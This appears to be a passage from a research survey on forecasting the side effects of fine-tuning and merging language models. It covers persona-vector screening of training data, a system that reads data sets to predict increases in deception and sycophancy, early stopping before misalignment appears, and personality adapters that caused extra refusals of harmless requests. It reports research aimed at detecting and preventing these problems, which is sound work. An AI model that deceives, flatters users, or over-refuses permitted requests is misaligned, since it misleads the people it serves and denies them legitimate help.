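### Projecting the training data onto a trait

Persona vectors can apply a similar idea to measure each training example. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and Lambert (2026) describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes system prompts that bring out or suppress the trait. The persona vector v is the difference between the target model's average activations under the two kinds of prompt, as in the Big Five vectors of Feng and colleagues.

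To screen training data, the developer measures how far each example's activations differ from the model's own along this vector:

d = (h_example − h_own) · v / ‖v‖

A large positive d means the training answer expresses more of the trait than the model normally would, so training on it is likely to strengthen the trait. The comparison with the model's own activations is important because flattering answers probably won't change a model much if it already flatters users to the same degree.

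Lambert reports that this screening can flag examples that get past language models used as content filters. It needs access to the model's activations and a separate vector for each trait, so it misses any trait nobody thought to measure. It may also miss links that don't show in the model's current behavior, such as those Hahm and colleagues created with documents.

Persona vectors may also help forecast which traits will conflict. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined them in pairs while the models were running. Traits weakened each other only when steering could easily change both, while traits that the models already showed naturally were stable. The paper leaves open whether this pattern also holds for fine-tuning or in other models. If it holds for fine-tuning, a developer could measure how easily steering changes each trait on its own and check for conflicts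 between traits that change easily.

### Reading the data before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can forecast misbehavior by reading the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. For each combination, the forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would increase the failure more than harmless fine-tuning does.

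The main score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. When asked directly, leading language models scored 0.48 to 0.65, and models that forecast their own behavior scored 0.45.

The researchers' own system scored 0.80 on data sets and models held out from its training, and the held-out models were all stronger than those it had learned from. An AI agent first searches the data for harmful patterns, and a language model then rates how coherently they push toward each kind of failure. A simple statistical model combines four inputs: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tunes, and how often the original model shows it.

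The statistical model relied almost entirely on one of the two ratings, the data's highest rating for any failure. For example, how strongly the data pushed toward some kind of bad behavior predicted sycophancy better than how sycophantic the data were. This fits the persona view, in which bad data bring out a character with several bad traits.

The forecasts are still far from precise. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so forecasting a 22% chance for every case would give an average squared error of 0.172. The system's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower.

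Chen and colleagues also used the system to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full dataset. But in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error. Multiple-choice questions may also miss misalignment that appears only with a particular cue, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

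The system doesn't need the target model's activations, so developers can use it with commercial models whose internals they can't see. Two other methods from 2026, one by Bergen and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, do need activations to forecast side effects.

Some of the 32 data sets mixed harmful examples into ordinary conversations, so the forecasts cover a simple form of joint training. The benchmark doesn't include merged models. To forecast the result of merging two adapters, a developer could run the system on each adapter's data set separately, but would still need a rule for combining the forecasts.

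### Trial runs

A developer can also start the training and watch for side effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. Testing during training, rather than only at the end, can therefore reveal a problem while there is still time to stop.

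A trial on a smaller model is less reliable. In the same study, only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned. Misalignment was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and its severity correlated with model size (0.67). Turner and colleagues produced misalignment in a model with half a billion parameters by using different data, so there is no fixed size threshold. But a small model that stays well behaved is weak evidence that a large one will. The *Alignment Forecasting* system also did better than forecasters that had access to weaker models' behavior after training on the same data.

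In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) merge an update with different partners many times and count how often its knowledge survives. Some updates survive consistently better than others, so the researchers treat mergeability as a property of the update itself. Zhou and colleagues object that this hides the influence of the partner and the merging method. Both can be right, since an update may survive well on average and still conflict with a particular partner. The developer of the companion chatbot has one partner in mind, so an average over many others would be of limited use.

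The additive prediction also relies on trial runs, because it requires testing each adapter alone. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits. They combined an adapter that raises extraversion in Llama-3.1-8B with one that lowers conscientiousness. Each of these two traits ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The other three traits were harder to predict.

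Side effects on refusals were also hard to predict. An adapter for high agreeableness made the model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. An adapter for high conscientiousness had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests by itself. Adding it to the agreeableness adapter, however, prevented most of the extra refusals while keeping much of the reduction in harmful compliance. The researchers also changed the adapters' strengths, which may explain part of the improvement.

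Loss of general ability was only roughly predictable. When Baines and colleagues combined five adapters, scores on a general-knowledge test tended to fall as the total strength increased. The loss was likely to be small up to a total strength of about 2, close to the limit Sun and colleagues found for merged personality vectors. Above that, the loss depended on which adapters were combined.

### New models and new pairs

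A forecasting method has to work on cases it wasn't fitted to. The table compares the four methods for which researchers fitted a forecast and measured its accuracy.

| Method | What it forecasts | Tested on new models? | Tested on new pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 28 measures (Zhou and colleagues) | Skill kept after merging | No | Yes |
| Adapter spectra (Paul) | Harmful compliance | No | No |
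| Description of the trained belief (Wu and colleagues) | Changes in untrained answers | Yes | No |
| Reading the training data (Chen and colleagues) | Increases in untrained misbehavior | Yes | No |

The only method tested on new pairs forecasts how much skill image classifiers keep, and the methods tested on new models forecast the effect of one round of fine-tuning. None has forecast the untrained behavior of a new pair of merged language models. Sweeney's score for training order doesn't either, because it predicts only which order gives a lower loss on a chosen target.

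The developer of the companion chatbot could forecast the side effects of the warmth data and the candor data separately, then test each adapter alone and add the measured shifts. The sum would be a reasonable first estimate of the merged model's warmth and candor, but it would be less reliable for behavior that neither data set targeted, such as how the model responds to a user in distress.
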